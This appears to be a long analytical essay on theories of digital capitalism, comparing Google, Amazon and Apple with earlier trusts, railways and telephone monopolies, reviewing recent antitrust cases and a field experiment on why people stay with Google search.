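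An owner would pay for help with selling because faster sales can raise the yearly surplus. Suppose the lamp maker has 80 to spend and can't make the next lamp until it has sold the last one. If a lamp takes two months to make and sell, the lamp maker earns a surplus of 20 six times a year, or 120. If an online marketplace cuts the time to one month, the yearly surplus rises to 240. The lamp maker can then pay up to 10 per lamp and be no worse off than before. At a fee of 15 it would keep only 60 a year, so it would stay away unless its old customers had moved to the marketplace.

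A whole industry can't gain this way for long. If all ten lamp makers sell twice as fast, they need twice as many buyers, and households can only use so many lamps. Each maker gains mostly by taking sales from the others, and all of them end up paying for advertising and delivery to keep their share of the market. That would explain how advertising and delivery companies can grow rich while the economy as a whole grows slowly.

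Pfeiffer's account suits the 2000s and 2010s well, but it may describe the intensification of an old stage. Baran and Sweezy had already described large corporations competing through spending on sales in 1966. AI could also make her theory outdated. Her book appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies now buy AI models to produce services, such as writing software and answering customers. If such uses come to earn more than advertising and online retail, digital technology will have transformed production after all.

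### Behaviour as a raw material

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues that the new source of profit is the data behind advertising. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) begins with Google, which needs some records of people's searches to improve its search engine. In the early 2000s, its engineers found that the remaining records helped predict which advertisements people would click. Zuboff calls these leftover data "behavioural surplus", a concept unrelated to Marx's surplus value. Companies use these data to make predictions, which they sell to advertisers in what she calls "behavioural futures markets".

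Better predictions of behaviour sell for more, so companies look for new sources of data. *Commodification and Disruption* gives the example of voice assistants, which could detect a cough and prompt an advertisement for cough drops. Zuboff argues that companies move from predicting behaviour to shaping it, because their predictions are most reliable when they have helped to bring about the outcome.

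The lamp maker can calculate what a prediction is worth. If it earns 20 from each sale and one in every 1,000 people who see its advertisement buys a lamp, it can pay up to 0.02 per view. If Google can find people who are more likely to buy, so that one in 200 does, a view is worth 0.10, and the extra 0.08 is the value of the data. But some of these buyers would have bought the lamp without seeing the advertisement, which is partly why Google could identify them. If four out of five would have, the advertisement adds only one sale per 1,000 views, and a view is again worth 0.02. A company can therefore predict what people will do very well and still have little influence over them.

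Much of Zuboff's evidence comes from patents, executives' statements and the history of Google and Facebook. It shows how much data the companies took and what they hoped to do with it, but provides less evidence that their methods worked. Stories of manipulation need to be checked individually. *Commodification and Disruption*, for instance, repeats a claim that Uber charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Uber's head of economic research said in 2016 that people with low batteries were more willing to accept higher fares, but he denied that the company used this to set prices.

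The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that Zuboff's focus on prediction and manipulation hides the problem of market power, and a dispute between Facebook and Apple supports her view. In 2021 Apple began to make iPhone apps ask for permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Facebook told investors the change would cost it about 10 billion dollars in 2022. Facebook had one of the world's largest collections of behavioural data, but in this case that mattered less than Apple's control of the phones and the app store.

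### Knowledge that others help to make

In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap turns to research and argues that a few companies hold an "intellectual monopoly". A company like Microsoft works with many universities and start-ups. Each partner knows its own part of a project, while the company sees all the parts and owns the computers and data it needs to combine them. It can then use each discovery to get ahead on the next one, so its lead in technology sustains itself, whereas Mandel thought firms had to keep renewing such a lead.

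Rikap supports this with counts of papers and patents. The big technology companies write many papers jointly with universities but co-own very few patents with them. This is good evidence of an unequal partnership but weaker evidence of a monopoly over knowledge, because rivals can read the papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, built its GPT models on it.

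Rikap's 2026 book adds that these companies mainly sell forms of governance, according to a summary from CECCAM, a Mexican research centre on rural affairs. They supply the email and calendars that organise people's days, and the systems with which governments run health care, education and armies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two thirds of the cloud computing business, and most Latin American governments use their clouds. Rikap's argument is stronger here, because access to published research doesn't enable a ministry with records on Microsoft's servers to change supplier.

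Three companies that share two thirds of a market still compete. *Coo-petencia Oligopólica y Rentismo Digital*, a study of the largest technology companies, finds them competing for the lead in the world market and describes them as "technological oligopolies" that live largely on rent. Newcomers have also entered the market. *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism*, a Verso essay by Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau, points out that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, quickly reshuffled a field that American companies had dominated. Rikap could answer that newcomers still need computing power, which the giants own, but then the scarce resource would be computers rather than knowledge.

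### Where the money came from

Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2017) explains why investors backed platforms. Like Brenner, Srnicek starts from manufacturing, where too many factories have competed for the same customers since the 1970s and profits have stayed low. Investors looked for better returns in internet companies in the 1990s, and again after 2008, when central banks cut interest rates almost to zero. Data was a new raw material for these companies, and the platform was the business best suited to collecting it.

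Staab adds a step to this argument by describing venture capital, the money that specialised investors put into new companies. These investors expect nine out of ten start-ups to fail. Someone who puts 10 into each of ten companies and loses nine of the stakes must get more than 100 back from the tenth to make a profit. A lamp shop that doubles in value would not be enough, so these investors need companies that might take over an entire market. That is why Uber could lose money on cheap rides for years.

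Srnicek's account fits the timing of Uber and Airbnb better than that of Google, which was already profitable in 2001. The account explains why investors had money to spend, but not why platforms could turn that money into profit, since cheap money also went into property and shale oil. Srnicek doubted that companies like Uber would survive once cheap money ran out. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023. By then passengers and drivers were used to finding each other on its app, which suits Staab's explanation better than Srnicek's.

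### A replacement or a dimension

The Argentine economist Claudio Katz makes the largest claim, that digital capitalism has replaced neoliberal globalisation. In El Ciudadano's *El capitalismo digital en apuros I* (2026), he calls this the main change of the past decade. He argues that technology companies gained their lead through the international supply chains that globalisation had created and through their own progress from faster computers to big data and AI. He adds that they profited from the bank rescues after 2008 and controlled the experiment with new ways of working during the pandemic. In El Ciudadano's *El capitalismo digital en apuros II* (2026), he writes that Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg are capitalists, who owe their fortunes above all to owning their companies.

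But Katz also says that the new model has "complemented or replaced" the one led by finance, and complementing a model is very different from replacing it. *Commodification and Disruption* favours the milder claim that digital and financial capitalism exist side by side. Venture capitalists influence how digital companies grow, and online advertising imitates financial markets by dividing attention into standard units that companies can trade. Katz, whose title means "digital capitalism in trouble", also thinks that the breakup of globalisation, the decline of American industry and the rise of China are already undermining the technology companies. If he is right, the new model has not had the stable period that the regulation school would require of a stage.

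Fuchs claims much less when he calls digital capitalism a dimension of capitalist society, in which owners now accumulate both capital and power through digital technology. This lets him extend the analysis to politics. Paderborn University's *New article by Christian Fuchs in the journal Philosophy & Social Criticism* describes his theory of a "digital fascism" that is rooted in capitalism and spreads through digital infrastructure. Fuchs avoids Katz's difficulty, because a dimension doesn't have to replace anything. But his claim is very hard to refute, since a dimension can be of any size and needs no starting date.

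Other writers do date the start of digital capitalism, but their dates span some seventy years. *Digital Capitalism in the 2020s* traces it to the American war economy of the 1940s, with its radar, early computers and huge demand for information about supplies. Staab dates the change to about 2000 and Katz to the past decade. They are dating different things, including a branch of industry, a way of selling and a ruling group. If digital capitalism began in the 1940s, it developed alongside Fordism and can't simply have succeeded it.

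### One stage or several national varieties

Most of these theories describe companies from the American West Coast. If the new features appear only there, they may belong to American capitalism rather than to a stage of capitalism in general. To indicate a new stage, they would also have to appear in countries with different laws, investors and governments.

American platforms spread abroad with few restrictions. In *Varieties of Digital Capitalism and the US–China Rivalry*, Schmalz calls this a "liberal-internationalized" form of governance and contrasts it with China's state-managed one. Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies grew behind the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites, and relied mainly on the home market until the mid-2010s.

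Srnicek's argument doesn't fit China well. Chinese platforms appeared while the country's factories were expanding fast, so weak manufacturing profits at home can't explain them. Srnicek could reply that some of their early money came from stagnating economies, as when the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a stake in Alibaba in 2000. But the platforms still became large while serving a growing industrial economy.

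Staab's market owners, on the other hand, exist in both countries. In 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about 2.8 billion dollars, for pressing merchants to sell only on its site. Only a marketplace that sellers can't do without can impose that rule. But such power doesn't always last. In 2025 Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan spent billions on discounts to win food-delivery customers from one another, and Meituan began losing money.

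The two countries differ most in how the state treats these owners. In November 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. State bodies later bought small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and these shares gave them a say in how the companies are run. *Between the USA-State Inc. and China's Party-State* (de Sousa Santos, 2026) describes two segments of one global capitalism, an American one in which the state serves the corporations and a Chinese one in which the party-led state directs the economy.

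This contrast is a little too simple. The American government can also give orders to platform owners, as it did in 2024 when a law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Chinese companies are not mere arms of the state either. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that people often describe Chinese AI as state-controlled, but uses the term "managed pluralism", which allows for companies that compete within limits.

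The European Union has few large platforms. In 2017 Staab saw the beginnings of a different model in Germany, where companies, research institutes and trade unions promoted "Industry 4.0", the digitalisation of manufacturing. German courts had ruled against UberPop, which connected passengers with unlicensed drivers, and Daimler's app mytaxi led the market for licensed taxis. Staab thought that established manufacturers might adopt digital services without driving down wages, though he left the outcome open. The model did not last in the taxi trade, where Daimler and BMW sold mytaxi's successor to the American company Lyft in 2025.

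The EU has concentrated on regulating markets that foreign companies own. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to companies it calls gatekeepers, and by May 2024 the European Commission had named seven, six of them American-owned and one Chinese. The act restricts each of the controls that a market's owner has. App stores must admit developers on fair terms. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products in rankings, stop sellers from charging less elsewhere, or use sellers' unpublished data to compete with them. European lawmakers thus treat the ownership of a market as a problem in its own right, much as Staab does.

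Durand Folco and Martineau propose a "world-systems analysis" to deal with such differences. Like Wallerstein, they take the world economy as their unit of analysis, and they examine how state and capital combine differently in China and the United States within a "global algorithmic capitalism". On this approach, Europe can belong to the new stage without owning any large platforms. The method's weakness is that it assumes one global system, whereas Schmalz sees two separate technological spheres emerging as American governments impose sanctions on Chinese companies and press their allies to do the same. His main example is network equipment for 5G, the current generation of mobile phone networks.

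National differences alone don't refute the idea of a stage, since mass production also differed between Sweden and the United States. It matters more whether the new source of profit survives under a different government. In February 2022 Chinese officials told food-delivery platforms to lower the fees they charged restaurants, and Meituan's shares fell by about 15 per cent in a day. If a government can decide how much a platform may charge, the high fees of American platforms may depend a good deal on American policy.

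## Platforms compared with trusts, railways and telephone monopolies

Governments were fighting over private tolls long before digital platforms existed. In the 1880s American farmers complained about railway charges in much the same terms that restaurants now use about delivery apps. Comparing platforms with earlier companies helps to show which of the platforms' methods are new. Court cases also provide evidence that theorists seldom get, because judges can make a company hand over its internal documents.

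### Four older cases

Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, refined about 90 per cent of American oil by 1880. Railways gave it secret discounts, known as rebates, in return for large and regular shipments. In 1885 a small Ohio line charged George Rice, an independent refiner, 35 cents a barrel and Standard 10 cents, and also gave Standard 25 of Rice's 35 cents. If Rice shipped 1,000 barrels and Standard shipped 2,000, Rice would pay 350 dollars, while Standard would pay 200 and receive 250. Rice went to court and won. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard into 34 companies.

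Railways had the most power in towns with a single line. Competition kept rates low on routes served by several lines, such as Chicago to New York, and each railway made up the money by charging more on stretches where it had no competitor. A farmer halfway along the route could pay more than a merchant whose grain travelled the whole distance. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 restricted this practice and banned unreasonable preferences between customers. Enforcement was weak until 1906, when Congress let a federal commission set maximum rates.

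The main patents of AT&T, the American telephone company, expired in the 1890s, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. AT&T refused to connect them to its long-distance lines. Under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised in 1913 to connect them, and over the following decades the government came to accept its monopoly. Public commissions controlled its prices, and it was expected to serve nearly everyone. It still had more than 80 per cent of American telephones when the Justice Department forced a break-up, which took effect in 1984.

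Company-town employers and putting-out merchants had power mainly over workers. In a company town, the employer also owned the houses and often the only shop. The railway-carriage maker George Pullman built one near Chicago, and after the financial crash of 1893 he cut wages by about a quarter without lowering rents. Putting-out was an older system, common in European textiles before factories. A merchant delivered wool or yarn to families who spun or wove it at home, paid them by the piece and sold the cloth. The families often owned their tools but depended on the merchant for materials and buyers.

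### Shares of a chosen market

The table compares these companies with Google, Amazon and Apple. Courts have ruled on the Google figures, but some of the other figures in the lower half are estimates or accusations.

| Company | Market share | Charge to dependent firms | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, about 1880 | About 90% of US oil refining | 35 cents a barrel for Rice's freight, 25 of which went to Standard | Historical and court records |
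| Railway in a one-line town | All local rail freight | Sometimes more than for a longer journey | Regulated from 1887 |
| AT&T, early 1980s | Over 80% of US telephones | Prices under public control | Broken up in 1984 |
| Google, search | About 90% of US searches | Advertising prices it could raise with little fear of rivals | 2024 judgment, under appeal |
| Google, advertising technology | Over 90% of publishers' ad servers worldwide | 20% of sales on its exchange | 2025 judgment; Google is appealing |
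| Amazon | About 40% of US online retail | Close to half of sellers' revenue, with delivery and advertising | Market estimate and regulator's allegation; trial due in 2027 |
| Apple | Over 65% of US smartphone revenue | Up to 30% of app sales | Share is the government's allegation; trial still ahead |

All these percentages depend on what counts as the market. When the game company Epic sued Apple, it proposed a market of only apps for Apple's devices, where Apple's share would be 100 per cent. Apple proposed a market of all video games. In 2021 the judge chose transactions in mobile games, found that Apple had a little over half of them, and decided that Epic had not proved that Apple was a monopoly under federal law. In its case against Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, describes a market of "online superstores". Amazon replies that it competes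 with every shop in the country.

The same problem explains why Google won part of the advertising case. Judge Leonie Brinkema found monopolies in two of the three markets that the Justice Department proposed (Lima-Strong 2025, *Key Excerpts*). She rejected the third, "advertiser ad networks", because it covered only one side of a business that connects advertisers with publishers. In November 2025 another judge ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, has no monopoly, largely because he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors.

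American law doesn't punish companies for size alone. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled for US Steel, even though it made about half of the country's steel. A monopolist breaks the law only by gaining or keeping its position through improper means. A court may therefore rule against a company that dominates a narrow market and clear one that collects much more money by fair means. No court has had to decide whether Google's income is profit or rent, or whether Google is a capitalist company.

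The trial evidence is still useful for the narrower question of whether customers can leave. In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. A company that expects to lose no revenue from a worse product faces little of the competition on quality that capitalist firms ordinarily face.

### What dependent firms pay

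The advertising case is the clearest example of a toll. When someone opens a news page, the newspaper's ad server offers the empty space to advertising exchanges, which collect bids in a fraction of a second. Google owned the leading server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, and kept 20 per cent of sales on AdX. If a lamp maker paid 10 for a batch of ad views through AdX, the newspaper received 8, before any other fees.

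Brinkema saw the 20 per cent fee as a sign of monopoly because it stayed the same while other exchanges cut their prices, and few customers left. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, writes of "monopolistic tolls" and stresses that Brinkema repeatedly called Google's methods "coercive". By this the judge meant that publishers needed the advertisers on AdX, and Google gave them full access only if they used its server. In Marxist terms this is market dependence rather than feudal force, since a newspaper that refused would only lose money.

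The remedy is close to the imagined law that let the lamp maker move to another marketplace, which would show how much of the fee it paid was rent. The order of September 2026 requires DFP to work with other exchanges as it does with AdX. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that Google must also stop steering bids from its main buying tool to its own exchange, unless that serves the advertiser's instructions. If competition then forces the 20 per cent fee down, the size of the cut is a measure of the rent.

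The result may well be unclear. The duties last six years, not the fifteen the government requested, and Montoya points out that Brinkema refused nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. Brinkema also left out DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. Google is appealing the verdict, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department may also appeal.

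Apple's commission shows how hard it is to determine a fair toll. The judge in the Epic case heard an estimate that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 per cent, and ordered Apple to let developers tell users about cheaper ways to pay. Apple responded by charging up to 27 per cent on purchases outside its store. In April 2025 the judge held the company in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but found the complete ban excessive, and left room for a fee related to Apple's costs. Railway commissions also had to determine fair charges after 1906, which took decades of hearings and special accounts.

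Amazon's charges are larger but less well established. The FTC alleged in 2023 that sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue once advertising and delivery are included. That total combines tolls with payments for real services such as delivery, which sellers would still need if they left Amazon. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that sellers think the fees and policies have become worse since the suit. Amazon disputes the FTC's case, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree about whether to keep the late-March 2027 start date.

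The FTC's most interesting accusation is that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on their own websites by making their offers harder to buy on Amazon. Suppose the lamp maker could sell on its own website for 88, with the same costs of 80. It would keep 8 a lamp instead of the 5 it keeps after a marketplace fee of 15, and the customer would save 12. To avoid the punishment, the lamp maker would charge 100 everywhere, and people who never visit Amazon would pay prices that its fee has pushed up. A nineteenth-century railway had no such easy way to stop a farmer from selling more cheaply to customers down the river.

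A newer suit concerns what sellers pay to appear in search results. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) reports that the FTC and 22 states accuse Amazon of adding more than 20 billion dollars in hidden surcharges to its advertising auctions since 2019. Amazon had told advertisers that the winner paid just enough to beat the next bid. In an example from the technology news site TechSpot, a bidder who offers 15 dollars against a rival's 12 should pay 12.01. The complaint describes a "soft reserve", a minimum price that the system set after bidding closed. If that minimum was 14 dollars, the winner paid 14 and could not tell why, because Amazon controlled the data.

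Amazon calls the suit "misguided" and "flawed", Outlook Business reports. Even if every allegation is true, 20 billion dollars over about seven years is less than a third of the 68 billion Amazon now earns from advertising each year. Most of what sellers pay for visibility would therefore be an open charge, which is legal and which Staab's account of owned markets already explains. The secrecy is not new either, since Standard Oil's competitors didn't know what it paid the railways.

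### Paying to keep rivals out

Google won its lead in search with a better product, and the case against it concerned what it did afterwards. In his remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) recalls that Google paid billions for more than a decade to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Most users keep the default. Vaheesan puts the payment to Apple in 2022 at an estimated 20 billion dollars.

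In 2021 Google paid its partners a total of 26.3 billion dollars to keep its place in front of users, nearly as much as the 27.5 billion that Alphabet spent on research in 2020. Morozov uses the research figure to show that Google competes like a capitalist firm. Google does compete by improving its products, but it also pays to keep its position. Standard Oil combined the two in the same way, with efficient refineries as well as rebates.

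The effect on rivals is similar in the two cases, but the money flows in opposite directions. Railways charged Standard less because it brought them so much freight, whereas Google pays Apple for access to its customers. If platforms are lords, as Varoufakis thinks, then Google is a lord that pays dues to another. Evidence at the trial put Apple's share at 36 per cent of the revenue from searches in Safari, so when the lamp maker pays 1 dollar for a click there, Apple receives 36 cents.

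These payments also protect Google's lead in quality, because a rival that gets few searches misses out on the feedback effect that Durand described. To address this, Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data from its index and from users' searches with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* gives the judge's reasons for allowing Google's payments to be the default. Without them, phone makers might invest less and charge more, and small browser companies that have come to depend on Google's money might suffer. State governments want the appeals court to ban the payments anyway. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their complaint that Google stays "free to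 buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the federal government has also appealed against this part of the ruling. Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* says both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026.

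### Carriers that also trade

A company that carries other firms' goods while selling its own can favor itself. Some American railways owned coal mines and competed with the independent mines along their tracks. In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves, but the Supreme Court soon let them keep shares in separate mining companies. AT&T bought most of its equipment from its own factories and long banned customers from attaching anyone else's devices to its lines. It fought for years to stop people from clipping a plastic cup to the mouthpiece for privacy.

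European regulators have dealt with the modern version most directly. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and demoting competing ones. The best-placed rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google another 2.95 billion euros for favouring its own ad exchange, AdX, and Google said it would contest the fine. The Commission also fined Apple 500 million euros in April 2025 for stopping developers from directing users to cheaper offers, and Apple challenged the fine in court.

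Controlling the route also gives a company information about its competitors. In 1904 the journalist Ida Tarbell published evidence that railway clerks had supplied Standard with reports of rival refiners' shipments, which it could use to undercut them. Google needed no informers because, under a rule known as "Last Look", its exchange AdX could see the best bid from other exchanges before making its own. If the best rival bid for a view was 5.00, AdX could win with 5.01. Publishers tried to help rival exchanges by setting a higher minimum price for AdX, but Google later banned this. Montoya describes a pattern in which Google replaced one disputed policy with another.

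After an investigation into similar conduct, Amazon made binding promises to the European Commission in 2022 not to use sellers' private data for its own retail business and to treat sellers equally when choosing the offer that shoppers see first. In the United States, the FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which other shops would follow its price rises, and raised prices where they would. The agency says Amazon gained more than 1 billion dollars this way. If the FTC is right, Amazon and its competitors raised prices together without the hotel meetings and agreements that railway managers once used to fix rates.

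Judges must now choose, as Congress did with the coal railways, between separating the two businesses and policing how the owner runs them. In 1912 the Supreme Court chose the milder option for a group of companies that owned the railway bridges and terminals at St Louis, ordering it to admit other railways on equal terms. Brinkema's remedy for Google is similar. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her view that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. That objection is stronger now than it would have been in St Louis, where anyone could see which trains were crossing the bridge.

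### Power over workers

Platforms often have less direct power over workers than nineteenth-century employers did. Miners in some company towns received part of their pay in scrip, tokens that only the company's shop accepted at full value. From the 1860s, Pennsylvania let railways and then mining and iron companies employ their own police, with powers granted by the state. Strikers who lived in company houses could lose their homes along with their wages. This was extra-economic coercion in a fairly strict sense, yet the industry was clearly capitalist. An Uber driver, who faces no armed guards and can switch to another app, seems no nearer to serfdom than a Pennsylvania coal miner of 1900.

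Company towns also show that dependence doesn't always lead to higher prices. Employers had the most power where workers couldn't move, but miners moved between coalfields and employers had to compete for them. The economic historian Price Fishback found that this was partly why many company stores charged about as much as independent shops nearby.

Putting-out is a closer parallel to app work. The weaver worked at home on his own loom, as a driver uses her own car, and in both cases a firm controls access to customers and pays by the piece. But merchants could not watch people working at home. Spinners kept back some of the wool or wound short lengths of yarn, and in 1777 the British Parliament let worsted manufacturers in the northern counties appoint inspectors to catch them. Factories solved the problem by bringing workers under one roof. An app can record every trip and every minute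 of delay, so the firm gets much of the supervision a factory provides without having to own one.

Warehouse workers have also become easier to monitor. The French data protection authority, which fined Amazon's French warehouse business in 2023, said the company's system registered when a worker's scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more. A foreman with a stopwatch could have timed such pauses in 1910, but only for a few workers at a time.

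### Where the precedents run out

Rebates, exclusive deals and tolls on dependent firms all have clear precedents, and so does private rule-making. On 18 November 1883, for example, railways divided North America into time zones for their own convenience. Most cities followed, although Congress didn't write the zones into law until 1918.

The Ohio railway set one price for Rice and another for Standard, which is a partial precedent for treating customers individually. But someone had to negotiate each deal. A mail-order catalogue of 1900 showed every household the same lamps at the same prices, while Amazon can arrange its catalogue separately for each shopper and rearrange it a minute later. Google estimated in its court filings that its ad exchange handles 55 million requests a second, which no staff of clerks could do. Shoppers and newspapers can't easily check whether others got the same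 treatment. This changes the form of competition, because a seller can't respond to a rival's offer if it doesn't know who saw it.

The other novelty is the very low cost of adding a user. AT&T had to string a wire to every new subscriber, and employed about a million people before its break-up. The messaging service WhatsApp had about 450 million users and 55 employees when Facebook bought it in 2014. A railway could also carry an extra passenger for almost nothing, but only until the train was full, and it had to lay track to enter another country.

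The low cost of expanding helps explain how Google took about 90 per cent of searches in so many countries, but it also helps newcomers. A competitor to AT&T needed its own wires, whereas TikTok reached Meta's users through phones they already had. The judge who found that Meta has no monopoly relied on this kind of competition. Platforms' advantages last when they are hard to copy, as with records of past searches or a marketplace that already brings buyers and sellers together.

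### Companies and the state

Durand argues that platforms take over functions that belong to the state. Trump's 2025 inauguration has been read as a show of tribute, but Jacobin also gives the opposite reading, in which owners with close ties to the state use politics to enrich themselves.

The railways fit both readings. Between 1850 and 1871 the federal government granted them about 130 million acres, an area larger than California. They received alternate squares of land beside the track, which they could sell or borrow against. The government kept the other squares, hoping to sell them for more once trains were running. In return for the land, the companies carried troops and official freight at reduced rates. Union Pacific's directors sold congressmen cheap shares in a construction company that was overcharging the railway. Yet in December 1917 the government took control of the railways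 for the war and ran them until 1920.

AT&T's relation to the state was closer and steadier. It accepted price control and got a protected monopoly in return. It also ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the government from 1949 to 1993. But the government was divided over whether to break up the company. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed a breakup, arguing that the country's defence depended on AT&T's network, but the Justice Department went ahead with it.

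The same holds today. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to 9 billion dollars. The first Trump administration brought the search case, the Biden administration brought the advertising case, and the FTC sued Amazon over its auctions in August 2026, more than a year into the second Trump administration. Owners who had captured the government would probably have had at least one of these suits dropped. But Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts to break up a large technology company, all of which failed, and ABC News reported that Alphabet's shares had risen 45 per cent since the search remedy. Judges, rather than politicians close to the companies, decided against the breakups.

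Durand's case is stronger in the details of public administration. In 2020 the British government designed a Covid contact-tracing app that stored records centrally. Apple limited what such apps could do in the background on its phones, and in a trial the app detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones. That June Britain gave up its design and adopted one from Apple and Google. Many people thought the new design protected privacy better, but two unelected companies had settled a question of public health and privacy.

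Platforms in the United States have not had to take on the obligations that AT&T accepted in return for its monopoly. No commission approves Amazon's fees or requires it to serve every seller. The closest equivalent to the railways' land grants is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress attached no price controls to it. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes some way towards treating platforms as regulated carriers, but it mostly governs access and conduct and lets the companies set their own fees.

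For other governments the harder problem is that the companies are foreign, which also has precedents. The American company ITT built Spain's telephone network in the 1920s and later owned most of Chile's. Spain bought out ITT's holding in 1945, and Chile took over ITT's Chilean company in 1971. In both countries the exchanges and wires were already on national soil. A government that keeps its records with Amazon or Microsoft could seize a local data centre, but the engineers who update its software would still work for a company in or near Seattle.

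## What studies of users and workers show

Court records show how Google, Amazon and Apple treat the firms that depend on them, but contain less about users and drivers. Varoufakis makes three claims about these people that outsiders can test. He argues that users cannot really leave a platform because they would lose too much, that platforms replace market prices with a separate price for each shopper, and that software sets each worker's pay individually.

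### Paying people to change search engine

Most people search with Google, either because they prefer it or because something keeps them from switching. Google says that competition is "only a click away". *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that separated the possible reasons. In spring 2024, 2,354 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop. Before the experiment, 96 per cent used Google for most searches. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups, each of which tested a different reason for staying with Google.

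| Possible reason for staying with Google | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the settings is too much trouble | Asked people to choose a search engine and guided them through the settings | 1.2% chose Bing |
| People don't know the alternative | Paid 10 dollars for two weeks on Bing, then asked people to choose again | 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing |
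| People never think about the setting | Paid 10 dollars for two days on Bing, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches |

Nearly all of those who chose with guidance picked Google. They had help and were paying attention, so neither effort nor forgetfulness explains the choice. They thought Google was better, partly because they had never used Bing. For some of the paid users, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, and these users did not come to rate the results as more relevant. Google users had apparently expected Bing's normal results to be about as bad as the reversed ones.

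Habit is harder to isolate. Of the people who chose to keep Bing after two weeks, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). Of those still using Bing after the two-day payment, 42 per cent had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent wanted to keep it.

The researchers combined these results in a model of how many people leave the search engine that came with their browser:

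share who leave = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the proportion of users who never think about the setting, and S is the proportion of the others who expect the alternative to be better by enough to justify the trouble of changing. That trouble turned out to be negligible, but φ was 34 per cent, so only 66 per cent would leave even if everyone who thought about the setting preferred the alternative (S = 1).

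Most people were only weakly attached to Google. In the model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would use Bing for two weeks in return for 3.20 dollars. An offer of 1 dollar moved 31 per cent of searches to Bing, but 25 dollars moved only 74 per cent, so a minority are strongly attached to Google. If all users were attentive and judged quality correctly, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, mainly because people prefer it.

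The reversed results also show how far a search engine can steer people, an ability that Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, call performative power. Before the reversal, people clicked results that Bing had ranked about second on average. Afterwards, they clicked results that Bing had originally ranked about fifth. But clicks on the top link fell from 24 to 8 per cent of searches, so people were not simply clicking whatever came first.

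The sample limits these conclusions. The participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so 10 dollars may tempt them more than it would most people, and only 1,461 remained in the final analysis. The experiment left out phones, where Google pays Apple for its position. Three of the authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google in litigation.

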